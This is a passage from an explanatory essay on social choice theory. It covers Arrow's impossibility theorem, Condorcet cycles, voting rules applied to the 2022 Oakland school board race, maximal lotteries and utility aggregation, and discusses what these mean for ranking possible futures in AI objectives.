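In the first profile, everyone prefers B to C, so B beats C. Since A ties with B, A must beat C. In the second profile, everyone prefers C to B, so C beats B and must also beat A. Yet in both profiles groups 1 and 3 prefer A to C and group 2 prefers C to A, so a rule that ranks A and C using only the groups' preferences between them must give the same result both times.

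The reversed cycle can occur only under a rule where support hurts an option. Kenneth May, who ran the experiment on marriage partners, proved in 1952 that only majority rule treats people and options equally and responds positively to votes. Responding positively means that extra support never hurts an option and always breaks a tie, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### How the proof works

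Arrow's conditions allow some people to count for far more than others, as long as no one always prevails. The proof by Livson and Prokopenko, which extends one by D'Antoni, still depends on the rankings of the three groups. It starts from a rule that meets the first four conditions and shows that the rule has a dictator.

Call a set of people decisive for X over Y if X beats Y whenever they all prefer X and everyone else prefers Y.

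1. A set that is decisive for one pair is decisive for every pair. Suppose it is decisive for A over B. Let its members rank A-B-C and everyone else B-C-A. A beats B, and B beats C by unanimity, so A beats C. By independence, the set is therefore decisive for A over C. Similar steps reach every other pair.
2. The whole population is decisive, by unanimity. Take a decisive set that contains no smaller decisive set. If it has more than one member, split it into two parts. Give the first part group 1's ranking, A-B-C, and the second part group 3's, C-A-B. Give everyone outside the set group 2's ranking, B-C-A.
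3. Both parts prefer A to B, so A beats B. Only the second part prefers C to B, and it isn't decisive, so B beats C. Only the first part prefers A to C, and it isn't decisive either, so C beats A. (The argument about the two profiles rules out ties.) This is a cycle, so the set must have just one member.
4. Let that person rank A-C-B, and let everyone else put C first. A beats C because the person is decisive, and C beats B by unanimity, so A beats B however the others rank A and B. By independence, the same holds in every other profile, and for every other pair. The person is a dictator.

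### The exact relation to Condorcet's paradox

Some methods of collective decision avoid Condorcet's paradox, although popular accounts sometimes claim that none do. A dictator's ranking never contains a cycle, and neither does a ranking fixed in advance or one produced by the Borda count, which scores options by their places on people's lists. These methods violate non-dictatorship, unanimity and independence respectively.

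Livson and Prokopenko prove that any rule meeting the other four conditions gives an intransitive result for at least one profile. Majority voting is one such rule, and Condorcet's paradox is its intransitive result. They also prove that, with three or more options, some profile produces a cycle through all of them, so none can come first. These results don't show how often such profiles occur.

Their definition of a cycle is also wider than the usual one, because it allows ties between neighbouring options as long as at least one comparison is strict. Suppose a rule says that X beats Y only if everyone prefers X, and that all other pairs tie. Under this rule A, B and C tie with each other. Everyone ranks D, the damaged version of C from the previous section, below C. So C beats D, but D ties with A and A ties with C. This is intransitive, and so a cycle in the wider sense, but the rule never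 produces a cycle of strict preferences. Whether such a rule is good enough depends on how much of transitivity one needs.

### Are Arrow's other conditions reasonable?

Independence is the most disputed condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that surprisingly little has been written to justify it. Arrow's original example was an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. He argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. But the condition is about what happens when preferences change, and the death changes nobody's preferences.

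In 1963 Arrow also defended independence by arguing that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. Gerry Mackie objects that independence also excludes preferences about available ones. In the 2000 presidential election, it would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank George W. Bush against Al Gore, even though Nader was on the ballot. Arrow's argument seems weaker still for world states, because the only way to learn how people rank whole futures is to ask them, and they can answer about impossible futures as easily as about possible ones. A better defence is that rules that violate independence tend to reward voters for misreporting their preferences.

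Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces Arrow's impossibility mainly to independence combined with "fixity", the requirement that one group preference settle every choice, whatever options are available. A parliament could do without fixity, but an objective that gives each world state one permanent score satisfies it by construction, so its designer has more reason to give up independence.

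Some economists objected instead to the use of many profiles. Ian Little argued in 1952 that if tastes change we get "a new world and a new order", and that the new order needn't resemble the old one in any particular way. After all, humanity has only one actual profile. Arrow answered that we have to choose the rule before we know that profile. The theorem also has versions for a single profile, which Parks proved in 1976 and Kemp and Ng proved independently the same year. These versions replace independence with the requirement that a rule treat two pairs of options alike whenever the same people are on each side in both pairs.

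This requirement is hard to accept for world states. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and each cares only about his own wealth. Paul favors a transfer from Peter to himself and Peter opposes it, but the same would be true if Paul were the rich one. A rule based only on preferences must therefore treat the transfer the same way in both cases. Independence alone would let a rule consider who is rich, but the first step of the proof shows that independence, unanimity and transitivity together rule this out whenever nobody is indifferent.

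### When only strict preferences must be transitive

Full transitivity also applies to ties, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, A must tie with C. The philosopher Frederic Schick proposed dropping this requirement. A group that preferred A to B and B to C would still have to prefer A to C, but its ties would not have to be transitive.

Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969, proves that this helps very little, because any rule that meets the remaining conditions is a "liberum veto oligarchy". The group always adopts the unanimous preferences of one set of people, the oligarchs, and is indifferent between two options whenever the oligarchs disagree about them. An oligarchy with only one member is a dictatorship.

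Among eight billion people, a small oligarchy would be a committee that overrules everyone else. If the rule must treat people equally, all eight billion have to be oligarchs, and the group can prefer one world state to another only if nobody has the opposite preference. Even one person who prefers the damaged wilderness would make D tie with C. Almost every pair of world states would then tie, so a system told to pick any unbeaten state could pick almost anything.

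### When only cycles are forbidden

Acyclicity is a still weaker demand that rules out only cycles of strict preferences. If A beats B and B beats C, A may tie with C but may not lose to it. Blau and Deb (1977) point out in *Social Decision Functions and the Veto* that acyclicity is enough to permit a choice from every finite set, because at least one option in the set must be unbeaten.

Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that even this demand can give one person a veto. *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977) restates the result. If a rule never produces a cycle and satisfies unanimity, independence and May's positive responsiveness, then there is a person whose preference for any X over any Y always prevents Y from beating X.

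Positive responsiveness is a strong condition for a large population, because it requires that one person's change of mind be enough to break any tie. A rule that requires 70% support to win doesn't satisfy this condition. With three options, that rule avoids cycles without giving any individual a veto.

Blau and Deb study rules that treat all options alike and never count extra support against an option. With as many options as people, such a rule must again give somebody a veto to avoid cycles. Suppose nobody has a veto. Then everyone except one person can always outvote that person. If each person has a different rotation of one ranking, exactly one person opposes each link of the resulting cycle, so the others outvote that person on every link and the group ranking is cyclic. If the rule must also treat people equally, everybody needs a veto.

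With fewer options than people, the veto belongs to groups. If nobody is indifferent, a rule that treats people and options alike needs a threshold above the earlier bound of (k − 1)/k to avoid every cycle among k options, so any group with a share of 1/k can block a win:

| Number of world states | Support needed for a win | Size of a blocking group among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 66.7% | about 2.7 billion |
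| 10 | more than 90% | 800 million |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 8 million |
| 1 million | more than 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 8 billion | everyone | 1 |

*Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) uses vetoes held by groups to prove impossibility theorems without the common assumption that there are more options than people. World states easily satisfy that assumption, since 33 yes-or-no issues can be combined in about 8.6 billion ways. Blair and Pollak's *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (1982) shows that, when options outnumber people, Arrow's other conditions give someone a veto over at least a certain number of pairs of options, even if the rule treats some options differently from others.

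Someone with such a veto who prefers X to Y can stop the group from ranking Y above X, but a system can still choose Y if the two are tied. The veto protects that person only if X is the default, which the system keeps unless another option beats it, so whoever chooses the default has great power.

### Does a society have preferences?

James Buchanan, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, thought Arrow was wrong to carry over a property of individual choice to collective choice. He made this objection in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (Buchanan, 1954). In a passage quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), he says that voting and the market rest on a "philosophy of individualism which presumes no social utility". Buchanan and Gordon Tullock develop the contrast in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, where they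 distinguish between treating the collective as a decision-maker with its own goals and treating the individuals who take part as the only real decision-makers.

Buchanan sees the cycle among A, B and C as just the results of three votes. Livson and colleagues make the related point that a cycle is a contradiction only if we have already assumed transitivity. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, where rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but the rules don't contradict themselves.

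Arrow first defended transitivity as part of rational choice. In 1963 he defended it differently, arguing that the final choice shouldn't depend on the path taken to it. This is a better answer to Buchanan, because people can object to an arbitrary outcome without believing that society has a mind. As the previous section showed, the order of votes can decide between A, B and C, and each group has reason to object when it does.

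Charles Plott developed Arrow's idea in 1973. He considered choosing in stages, where one divides the options into smaller sets, chooses from each, and then chooses among the winners. He found that transitive strict preferences are enough to keep the result from depending on how the options are divided, even if ties are inconsistent. Arrow's reply therefore supports only the weaker demand that Schick proposed, and by Gibbard's theorem, meeting that demand leads to an oligarchy.

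Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that Buchanan's critique is faulty. He criticizes economists who use it to treat Arrow's theorem as an argument against planning but not markets, and he finds no compelling case for exempting markets.

Buchanan's point seems right about a legislature, which has to reach decisions but doesn't need consistent goals. It doesn't help someone who has to write down a single objective. If there is no social utility for the objective to represent, its ranking of A above B comes partly from the designer.

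### Do cycles protect minorities?

The political scientist Nicholas Miller went further than Buchanan and argued that cycles can be good for a democracy. Pluralist theorists hold that a political system is more stable when disagreements cut across one another, so that no group always loses. Miller (1983) observes in *Pluralism and Social Choice* that the preference patterns these theorists consider stabilising are essentially the ones that social choice theory associates with unstable majorities. If majorities are cyclic, today's losers can hope to win the next vote, which gives them a reason to stay in the system.

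Miller (1992) makes part of the argument precise in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*. A permanent loser is someone on the losing side of every head-to-head vote. If there is one, the majority relation is that person's ranking in reverse, so it is transitive. If someone wins every vote, the majority relation is their own ranking and is likewise transitive. A cycle therefore rules out both permanent winners and permanent losers. Each of the three groups, for example, wins two of the three votes and loses one.

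A transitive majority can be much harsher on a minority than a cyclic one. If 60% of people rank the futures A-B-C and 40% rank them C-B-A, the minority loses every pairwise vote.

But a group can avoid permanent losers without a cycle. In Miller's example, three voters rank four options X-V-Y-Z, Y-V-X-Z and Z-V-Y-X. The majority ranking is V-Y-X-Z, which has no cycle, yet everyone wins some votes and loses others. V, the compromise that everyone ranks second, is the Condorcet winner. If the choice is irreversible, such a compromise protects voters better than a cycle does, because nobody ends up with their worst option.

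Miller's defence of cycles largely fails when one decision permanently settles the future. If humanity permanently chooses B, Group 3, which ranks B last, gains nothing from having been in the majority for C over A and for A over B. Miller doubted in 1992 that being a permanent winner matters much politically, because people care more about the final choice than about the votes along the way. Before the final decision, uncertainty about who will win may still encourage the groups to compromise, but that incentive disappears if one of them controls the order of the votes.

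The argument does give people a reason to prefer a future in which they can still change course. To count that ability, they have to include it in the descriptions of the world states they rank. A cycle among permanent futures doesn't give them the ability to change course.

### Choosing an option without ranking them all

A single choice requires only one acceptable option, so the group preference need not be a ranking or even acyclic. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems*, keeps majority voting but assumes more cautious voters. A voter refuses to replace X with Y if a majority could then replace Y with something that voter likes less than X. An option is stable if no majority of such voters would vote to replace it.

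In the example, groups 2 and 3 both prefer C to A. But B could then beat C, and group 3 likes B less than A, so it won't risk voting for C. Only group 2 votes for C, so A is stable. B and C are stable by the same reasoning, so caution stops the cycling but doesn't settle which future to choose. This stability also depends on there being another vote. If the choice of C would be final, group 3 votes for it because there is no risk of ending up with B.

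Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that an unbeaten option can exist even when preferences are not transitive. His theorem applies when the options form a bounded region that includes its edges and has no gaps or dents, such as a disc. Preferences must be continuous, which means that if Y beats X, options very close to Y beat options very close to X. They must also be convex, which here means that no option is a mixture of options that beat it.

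The theorem was about consumers, but it applies to any preference relation that meets its conditions, including a group's. Majority preferences, however, often fail to be convex even when every individual's are. If three people's ideal points form an equilateral triangle, a short move from the centre towards the middle of any side brings the outcome closer to two of the three corners, so it wins by two votes to one. The centre is then a mixture of three points that all beat it, which could not happen if the majority preference were convex.

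A higher threshold can restore convexity. Suppose a win requires more than two thirds of the votes, and some point on the map is a mixture of points that beat it. At most three of those points are needed to produce the mixture. Three majorities of more than two thirds must have a member in common, so at least one person prefers each of these three or fewer points to their mixture, which is impossible if everyone's preferences are convex. Therefore an unbeaten point always exists under this rule, even if other points form a cycle. In d dimensions, the same argument requires a threshold above d/(d + 1), which is 99% for 99 dimensions.

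Individual preferences over world states may not be convex either. Group 3 wants industry to stay small or leave the planet, and it likes a slow spread across the Earth least. If B is roughly a mixture of A and C, group 3 prefers both A and C to their mixture, so Sonnenschein's theorem does not guarantee that an unbeaten future exists.

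## Voting rules and lotteries that choose from a cycle

Anyone who picks one option from a cycle has to override at least one majority, and voting rules differ in which one they override. The 2022 Oakland school board race had such a cycle. By Todd and Volić's count, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

Oakland used instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots to each voter's next choice, and repeats until someone has a majority. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) describes a counting error. The software left 235 ballots out of the first round because their top line was blank or held a write-in name. As a result, Hutchinson came last and was eliminated, and Resnick took office. In the corrected count,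 Manigo came last by 37 votes, so Hutchinson faced Resnick in the final round and won. Resnick resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

McCune's table of ballots gives slightly different margins of 256, 599 and 48, and the 256 matches the official result. The calculations below use Todd and Volić's margins, but McCune's margins produce the same winners.

### Dropping the weakest majority

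Minimax picks the candidate whose worst loss is smallest. Hutchinson's worst loss is by 46 votes, Resnick's by 299 and Manigo's by 557, so Hutchinson wins.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, builds a whole ranking from the largest majority down:

1. Accept the largest majority, Resnick over Manigo (557).
2. Accept the next largest, Hutchinson over Resnick (299), since it is consistent with what has gone before.
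3. Skip Manigo over Hutchinson (46), since it would complete a cycle.

This ranks Hutchinson first, Resnick second and Manigo third.

*The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) describes a rule that also counts indirect wins. A path from X to Y is a chain in which each candidate beats the next, and its strength is the smallest margin in the chain. X ranks above Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path from Y to X.

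| Pair | Strongest path | Strongest path back |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson and Resnick | direct, 299 | Resnick to Manigo to Hutchinson, 46 |
| Hutchinson and Manigo | through Resnick, 299 | direct, 46 |
| Resnick and Manigo | direct, 557 | Manigo to Hutchinson to Resnick, 46 |

The result is again Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo.

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that agrees most with the voters' pairwise preferences. The ranking Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo follows majorities of 299 and 557 and goes against one of 46, so it scores 299 + 557 − 46 = 810. The next best ranking (Resnick, Manigo, Hutchinson) scores 304.

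Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) explain in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* that all four rules always agree when there are three options, because each then amounts to Condorcet's own proposal to discard the smallest majority. The four results are therefore not separate arguments for Hutchinson. Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats, leaves all three tied, since each beats one.

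The 2021 Minneapolis council race works the same way. The smallest majority in its cycle was Robin Wonsley Worlobah's 15-vote win over Yusra Arab, and dropping it makes Arab the winner. Todd and Volić's comparison of voting rules lists Worlobah, who won the actual election, as the winner under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze. That entry contradicts the margins they report for the race.

### Adding up the margins

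The Borda count gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. If everyone ranks every option, this produces the same order as adding up each option's margins, counting losses as negative. In Oakland, Resnick's total is 557 − 299 = 258, Hutchinson's is 299 − 46 = 253, and Manigo's is 46 − 557 = −511, so Resnick wins by 5.

However, about 30% of the voters in McCune's table named only one of the three candidates, so the Borda winner depends on how the unnamed candidates are scored. Adding margins treats those two as tied, giving each half a point. McCune tried two other conventions. If unnamed candidates get nothing, Resnick wins by 774 points. If they get one point each, Hutchinson wins by 139, with Manigo second and Resnick last.

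Even with complete ballots, the Borda count can reject a Condorcet winner. Condorcet gave an example with 81 voters:

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 |

In the full rankings behind these totals, A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and beats C by 60 to 21. But B has more first places than A and the same number of third places, so B wins under any rule that gives a fixed number of points for each place, with more points for higher places.

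*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrower majority. That can be attractive in a compromise, though critics think it gives bland options an unfair advantage.

In Oakland, the case for Hutchinson seems stronger. Manigo was the only candidate whom a majority preferred to him, with a lead of 46 among the roughly 22,700 people who expressed a preference between the two. Resnick lost to Hutchinson by 299. McCune also leans towards Hutchinson, but doubts that such a divided electorate has a "most deserving" candidate.

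### How the rules differ with more options

With four or more options, minimax can pick one that loses to all the others. Suppose that in each of the three groups who rank A, B and C, 45% of people rank a fourth future, E, above all three and 55% rank it below them. E then loses to each of the others by 55% to 45%, a margin of 10 percentage points. But A, B and C each lose to one of the others by 33 points, so minimax chooses E.

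Schulze lists three objections to minimax, and E illustrates all of them. J. H. Smith objected in 1973 that minimax can choose from outside the top cycle, which here contains only A, B and C. Tideman objected in 1987 that minimax's choice can depend on clones, which are options that every voter ranks next to one another. A, B and C are clones because nobody ranks E between them. If only one of them were available, E would lose to it, so E wins only because there are three of them. Donald Saari objected in 1994 that minimax can choose the same option as both best and worst. If everyone's ranking were reversed, E would win every vote by 55% to 45%, and minimax would choose it again.

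Schulze proves that his method avoids all three problems. It rarely makes a difference, though. In one set of simulations, it agreed with minimax in almost 99% of cases. More than 200 organisations now use the method, including the software project Debian. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for groups of people who disagree, also uses it.

Clones can also change the result of the Borda count, even without a cycle. Suppose 60 people prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X. Then Y′ is added, a version of Y that everyone considers slightly worse. The rankings become X-Y-Y′ for the 60 and Y-Y′-X for the 40. X gets 120 points, Y gets 140 and Y′ gets 40, so Y wins, although X would have won without Y′.

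The Borda count's sensitivity to near copies is a serious problem for ranking world states, because one can make a near copy of any future by changing a small detail. The ranking would depend on how many versions of each future were on the list, so an AI system that generates the list could change the ranking without misreporting anybody's preferences.

### When options or voters are added

No rule that decides votes between two options by majority can entirely prevent added options from changing the winner in a cycle. Whichever of A, B and C the rule picks, one of the other two beats that option head to head and would have won if the third had been missing. In Oakland, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson if Resnick hadn't run.

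In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) don't consider this unfair in itself, because Resnick's presence reveals a large majority against Manigo, which is a reason to stop treating her as the winner. They do object when an option would win without a newcomer and beats that newcomer head-to-head, but both lose once the newcomer joins. Their own rule, Split Cycle, prevents this. It finds the smallest majority in every cycle, discards all of these majorities at once, and keeps the options that are then unbeaten. At least one option always remains, but if several do, the group still needs a tiebreaker.

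Any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner also has a problem when electorates are combined, because two groups that each choose A may choose C when they vote together. Suppose six people hold the rankings of the three groups, two for each ranking, and the rule picks A. Three more people arrive, two with the ranking A-C-B and one with C-A-B. On their own, these three have A as their Condorcet winner, so the rule picks A for them too. But among all nine people, C beats both A and B by five votes to four, so the rule picks C. If the rule picks B or C for the first six, swapping the letters gives the same example. The Borda count avoids this problem because it adds up the points from the two electorates.

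Sometimes people even do better by staying at home. Suppose four options have these majority margins: W beats X by 4 and Z by 2, X beats Y by 2 and Z by 10, Y beats W by 10, and Z beats Y by 6. Two people with the ranking W-X-Y-Z are deciding whether to vote. Under minimax, this is what happens:

| | Worst loss if they stay home | Worst loss if they vote |
|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 8 |
| X | 4 | 6 |
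| Y | 6 | 4 |
| Z | 10 | 12 |

If these voters stay home, X wins. If they vote, their ballots weaken Z's win over Y and strengthen W's win over X, so Y wins, even though they prefer X.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options and at least 25 voters, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists will sometimes give a voter a worse result for voting than for staying home. This is the no-show paradox. With three options, minimax avoids it if ties are broken in a fixed order. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, used a computer search to lower the number of voters in Moulin's theorem from 25 to 12. They also found a rule that avoids the paradox with four options and up to 11 voters, so the number can't be lowered further.

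One person's absence will hardly ever matter among billions, but organised groups could gain by withholding their rankings. If a system estimates what people want instead of holding a vote, these groups could gain by keeping out of the data it learns from.

### A cycle with no weakest majority

These rules all produce a tie among the three futures in the original example, where every majority is two thirds. Any rule that treats all people equally and all options equally must produce the same tie.

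The three contests differ only in the names of the groups and options, so the rankings don't favour any option. Suppose a rule picked A. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the same three rankings, each held by a third of the population, so the rule has to pick A again. But it also has to pick B, the new name of the option it picked before, and it can't pick both.

A tiebreaker has to use something besides the rankings. Keeping the present state favours whichever option is closest to it, and giving someone a casting vote favours that person. A single extra voter would also break the tie. If that voter ranks the options A-B-C, C's majority over A becomes slightly smaller than the other two, and minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny all choose A. One ballot would then decide the future for billions of people, almost two thirds of whom prefer C to A.

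### Maximal lotteries

A group can also choose by lot, with probabilities that depend on the majority margins. These probabilities can come from a game in which two players each name a future without seeing the other's choice. The player whose future wins the head-to-head vote receives the majority margin from the other player. If there is a Condorcet winner, a player should always name it. If there isn't, an opponent who can predict the player's choice can beat it, so the player has to randomise.

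In 1928, John von Neumann proved that such a game always has a way of randomising that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Those probabilities form a maximal lottery. In symbols, write M(x, y) for the majority margin of x over y and p(x) for the probability of choosing x. The lottery p is maximal if

Σₓ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for every option y.

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965 that depends only on who wins each vote, not on the margin. Peter Fishburn independently proposed the idea in 1984 and studied it in more detail. Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have rediscovered it since.

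For a cycle of three options, one can work out the probabilities by hand. Suppose A beats B by x, B beats C by y, and C beats A by z, and let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three options. The lottery must not lose on average to any of them:

- Against A: cz − bx ≥ 0
- Against B: ax − cy ≥ 0
- Against C: by − az ≥ 0

If any of the three probabilities were zero, these conditions would force the other two to be zero, which is impossible because they sum to 1. So all three are positive. Multiplying the left-hand sides by a, b and c respectively and adding them gives zero. None of the terms is negative, so each must be zero. So cz = bx, ax = cy and by = az, which means that a : b : c = y : z : x. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

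The original example gives each future a probability of one third. In Oakland, the weights are 557 for Hutchinson, 299 for Manigo and 46 for Resnick:

| | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchinson | 557 | 61.8% |
| Manigo | 299 | 33.1% |
| Resnick | 46 | 5.1% |

(McCune's margins give 66.3%, 28.3% and 5.3%.)

Resnick gets the smallest chance even though he has the highest summed margin, while Manigo, who lost to him by 557 votes, gets a third. This is because a player who names Hutchinson too often gives the opponent a reason to name Manigo, the only candidate who beats Hutchinson. Naming Resnick counters Manigo, and he beats her by so much that a small chance of naming him is enough.

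The formula can also lower a candidate's chance of winning when he gains support. If one more voter moves Resnick above Manigo, his margin over Manigo rises from 557 to 559, and his chance falls from 46/902 to 46/904. The effect is tiny here, but it's hard to justify to Resnick's supporters.

Larger jumps are possible near a tie. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that maximal lotteries can be sensitive to small shifts in the population. If 22 people had switched from Manigo to Hutchinson, her lead over him would have shrunk to 2 votes and his chance of being chosen would have been about 65%. Two more switches would have made him the Condorcet winner, with a chance of 100%.

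Lotteries do not remove the influence of added options either. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example with the same pattern as the three futures. If only A and B are available, A wins with certainty. Adding C creates the cycle and raises B's chance of winning from zero to one third, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

### The case for these particular probabilities

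The main theoretical argument for maximal lotteries comes from Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. They start from two conditions:

- Population-consistency: if two separate electorates would both choose a certain lottery, they should also choose it when they vote together.
- Composition-consistency: replacing an option with several clones shouldn't change the chances of the other options. The clones should divide the original option's chance in the same way as they would if they were the only options.

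Suppose we replace C with two versions, C₁ and C₂, which everyone ranks next to each other where C used to be. A and B should each keep a one-third chance of being chosen. If most people prefer C₁ to C₂, C₁ should receive all of the remaining third.

Brandl and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, and that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that does. The theorem also assumes a few technical properties, such as that the rule is continuous and almost always gives a single lottery. Maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one, so the result partly reconciles Condorcet's approach with Borda's, whose count satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency.

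*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from shares of a population to any finite number of voters. It also shows that the theorem needs an unlimited supply of possible options, because with a fixed finite supply, other rules can satisfy both conditions. This requirement isn't much of a restriction for world states, because one can always describe another variation.

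The obvious alternative to a maximal lottery is random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and does what that person likes best. It satisfies population-consistency and keeps clones from changing the other options' chances, but it divides the clones' combined chance by first choices instead of by a vote among them. For A, B and C, it gives the same equal chances as a maximal lottery. The two methods differ once we add the compromise from the first section, which every group ranks second. A maximal lottery chooses the compromise with certainty because it beats A, B and C, while random dictatorship never chooses it because it is nobody's favourite.

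A maximal lottery also never chooses an option that everyone considers worse than another, so it would never choose the damaged wilderness that a series of majority votes could reach. The lottery may also be less random than one would expect. Brandl and colleagues report that, in simulations with up to 30 options under several assumptions about preferences, it had fewer than four possible outcomes on average.

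Randomising can also limit how badly a choice turns out. Suppose everyone wants the result to be close to them, half of the population is at option Y, the other half is midway between X and Y, and the vote is tied. If a rule picks X, people's average distance from the result is three times what it would have been with Y. A rule without randomness can't avoid this risk, because the vote would be tied in the same way if half of the people were at X instead of Y. Tossing a coin reduces the expected average distance to twice the best possible. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) notes that every rule in earlier work that guarantees a worst case below three times the best possible mixes a maximal lottery, or something close to one, with another rule.

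A lottery doesn't give an optimising system a ranking of world states. A system that maximises a score can't do better by randomising, because an average of several scores can't be higher than the highest of them. Its designer has to add the lottery separately, or train the system on head-to-head comparisons instead of a score, as Nash learning from human feedback does with language models.

### Is a lottery over world states fair?

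The lottery gives each of the three groups equal chances, one in three, of getting its favourite future, its second choice or its least favourite. But whichever future is drawn, two thirds of people would prefer the same alternative.

Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would see a lottery for a high-stakes office, such as the US presidency, as a failure of democracy. They think lotteries are better suited to frequent decisions, such as where a group of colleagues should have lunch. Good and bad luck roughly even out over many draws but not in one, so a cautious person facing a single draw may prefer a certain result to a lottery that looks better on average. This concern is strongest for a permanent choice of world state, because the lottery would never be repeated.

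On the other side, Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, two of the political scientists who rediscovered maximal lotteries, wrote that "nothing could be fairer". They thought the real question was whether society would accept so much reliance on chance, and pointed out that the citizens of ancient Athens chose many officials by lot.

The complaint that a majority would reject the outcome applies to any method of choosing among A, B and C, because two thirds of humanity would prefer another option to whichever one was chosen. A lottery at least gives no group a reason to say that the procedure was biased against it. But it depends on everyone accepting the result. If the draw produces A, groups 2 and 3 can still vote to replace it with C, which restarts the cycle. So people must commit to the result before the draw, when they don't yet know whether they will gain or lose by it.

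A more serious problem is that people might not want the lottery even before it is drawn. A maximal lottery does at least as well as any other lottery in expected majority margin, but a majority may still prefer another option to it. Suppose group 3 thinks A is almost as good as C and much better than B. Group 3 would then prefer A for certain to an equal chance of all three, and so would group 1, whose favourite is A. Two thirds of the population would vote to cancel the lottery and choose A.

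Instead of drawing lots, people could treat the probabilities as shares of time or of a budget, as Brandl and colleagues suggest. They argue that their conditions are just as natural in that case. Taking turns works well for music on a shared radio station but less well for whole futures, because the order matters when some changes are irreversible. Group 3 would have to go first, since its wilderness might not survive the other two futures, and it would have to hand over power when its time was up.

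Dividing land or other resources avoids the need to hand over power, but the probabilities of a maximal lottery often work poorly as shares. If 51% of people prefer X to Y and 49% prefer Y to X, the lottery gives X a probability of 100%. When only one option can win, this is the same as majority rule, but when a budget is divided this way, nearly half of the population gets nothing. Random dictatorship would split the budget 51 to 49, which seems much fairer.

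A world divided between the three ways of life is also a world state, so people can rank it against A, B and C. If it beats all three, no lottery is necessary. It might not beat them, because much of the disagreement is about the world as a whole. Someone in group 3 who wants the Earth to be mostly wild may not be satisfied if only a third of it is.

A compromise that loses every pairwise vote may still be better for everyone than the lottery. Suppose each group ranks the compromise third and values its four options, from best to worst, at 10, 8, 7 and 0. The compromise then loses to each of A, B and C by two thirds to one third, so a maximal lottery gives it no chance. But an equal chance of A, B and C is worth only 6 to each group, so everyone would prefer the compromise, which is worth 7. If the values were 10, 8, 1 and 0, everyone would prefer the lottery. The rankings are the same in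 both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can choose the compromise in the first case and the lottery in the second.

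## Adding up strengths of preference instead of counting votes

If each person gives every option a number for how strongly they want it, adding up the numbers cannot produce a cycle, because each option gets a single total.

There is also a moral case for counting strength of preference. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses an example by Pearce in which five children face two options. Under the first, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. The first option wins the vote four to one, although almost anybody would choose the second.

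Suppose the three groups value the three futures like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 11 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the totals put B first, A second and C last. Two thirds of people still prefer A to B, but having A instead of B gains group 1 only 1 and group 3 only 5, which together is less than the 10 that group 2 loses. The totals also put A above C, although two thirds of people prefer C to A.

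### Where the numbers come from

Economists usually measure strength of preference with lotteries. Group 1 gives B a 9 because it is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. Group 3 gives A a 5 because it is indifferent between A for certain and a coin toss between C and B.

This works for anyone whose preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and adding the same chance of a third outcome to two lotteries must not change which one the person prefers. Continuity, the fourth axiom, rules out outcomes so good or bad that no probability could balance them. A person whose preferences satisfy all four always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

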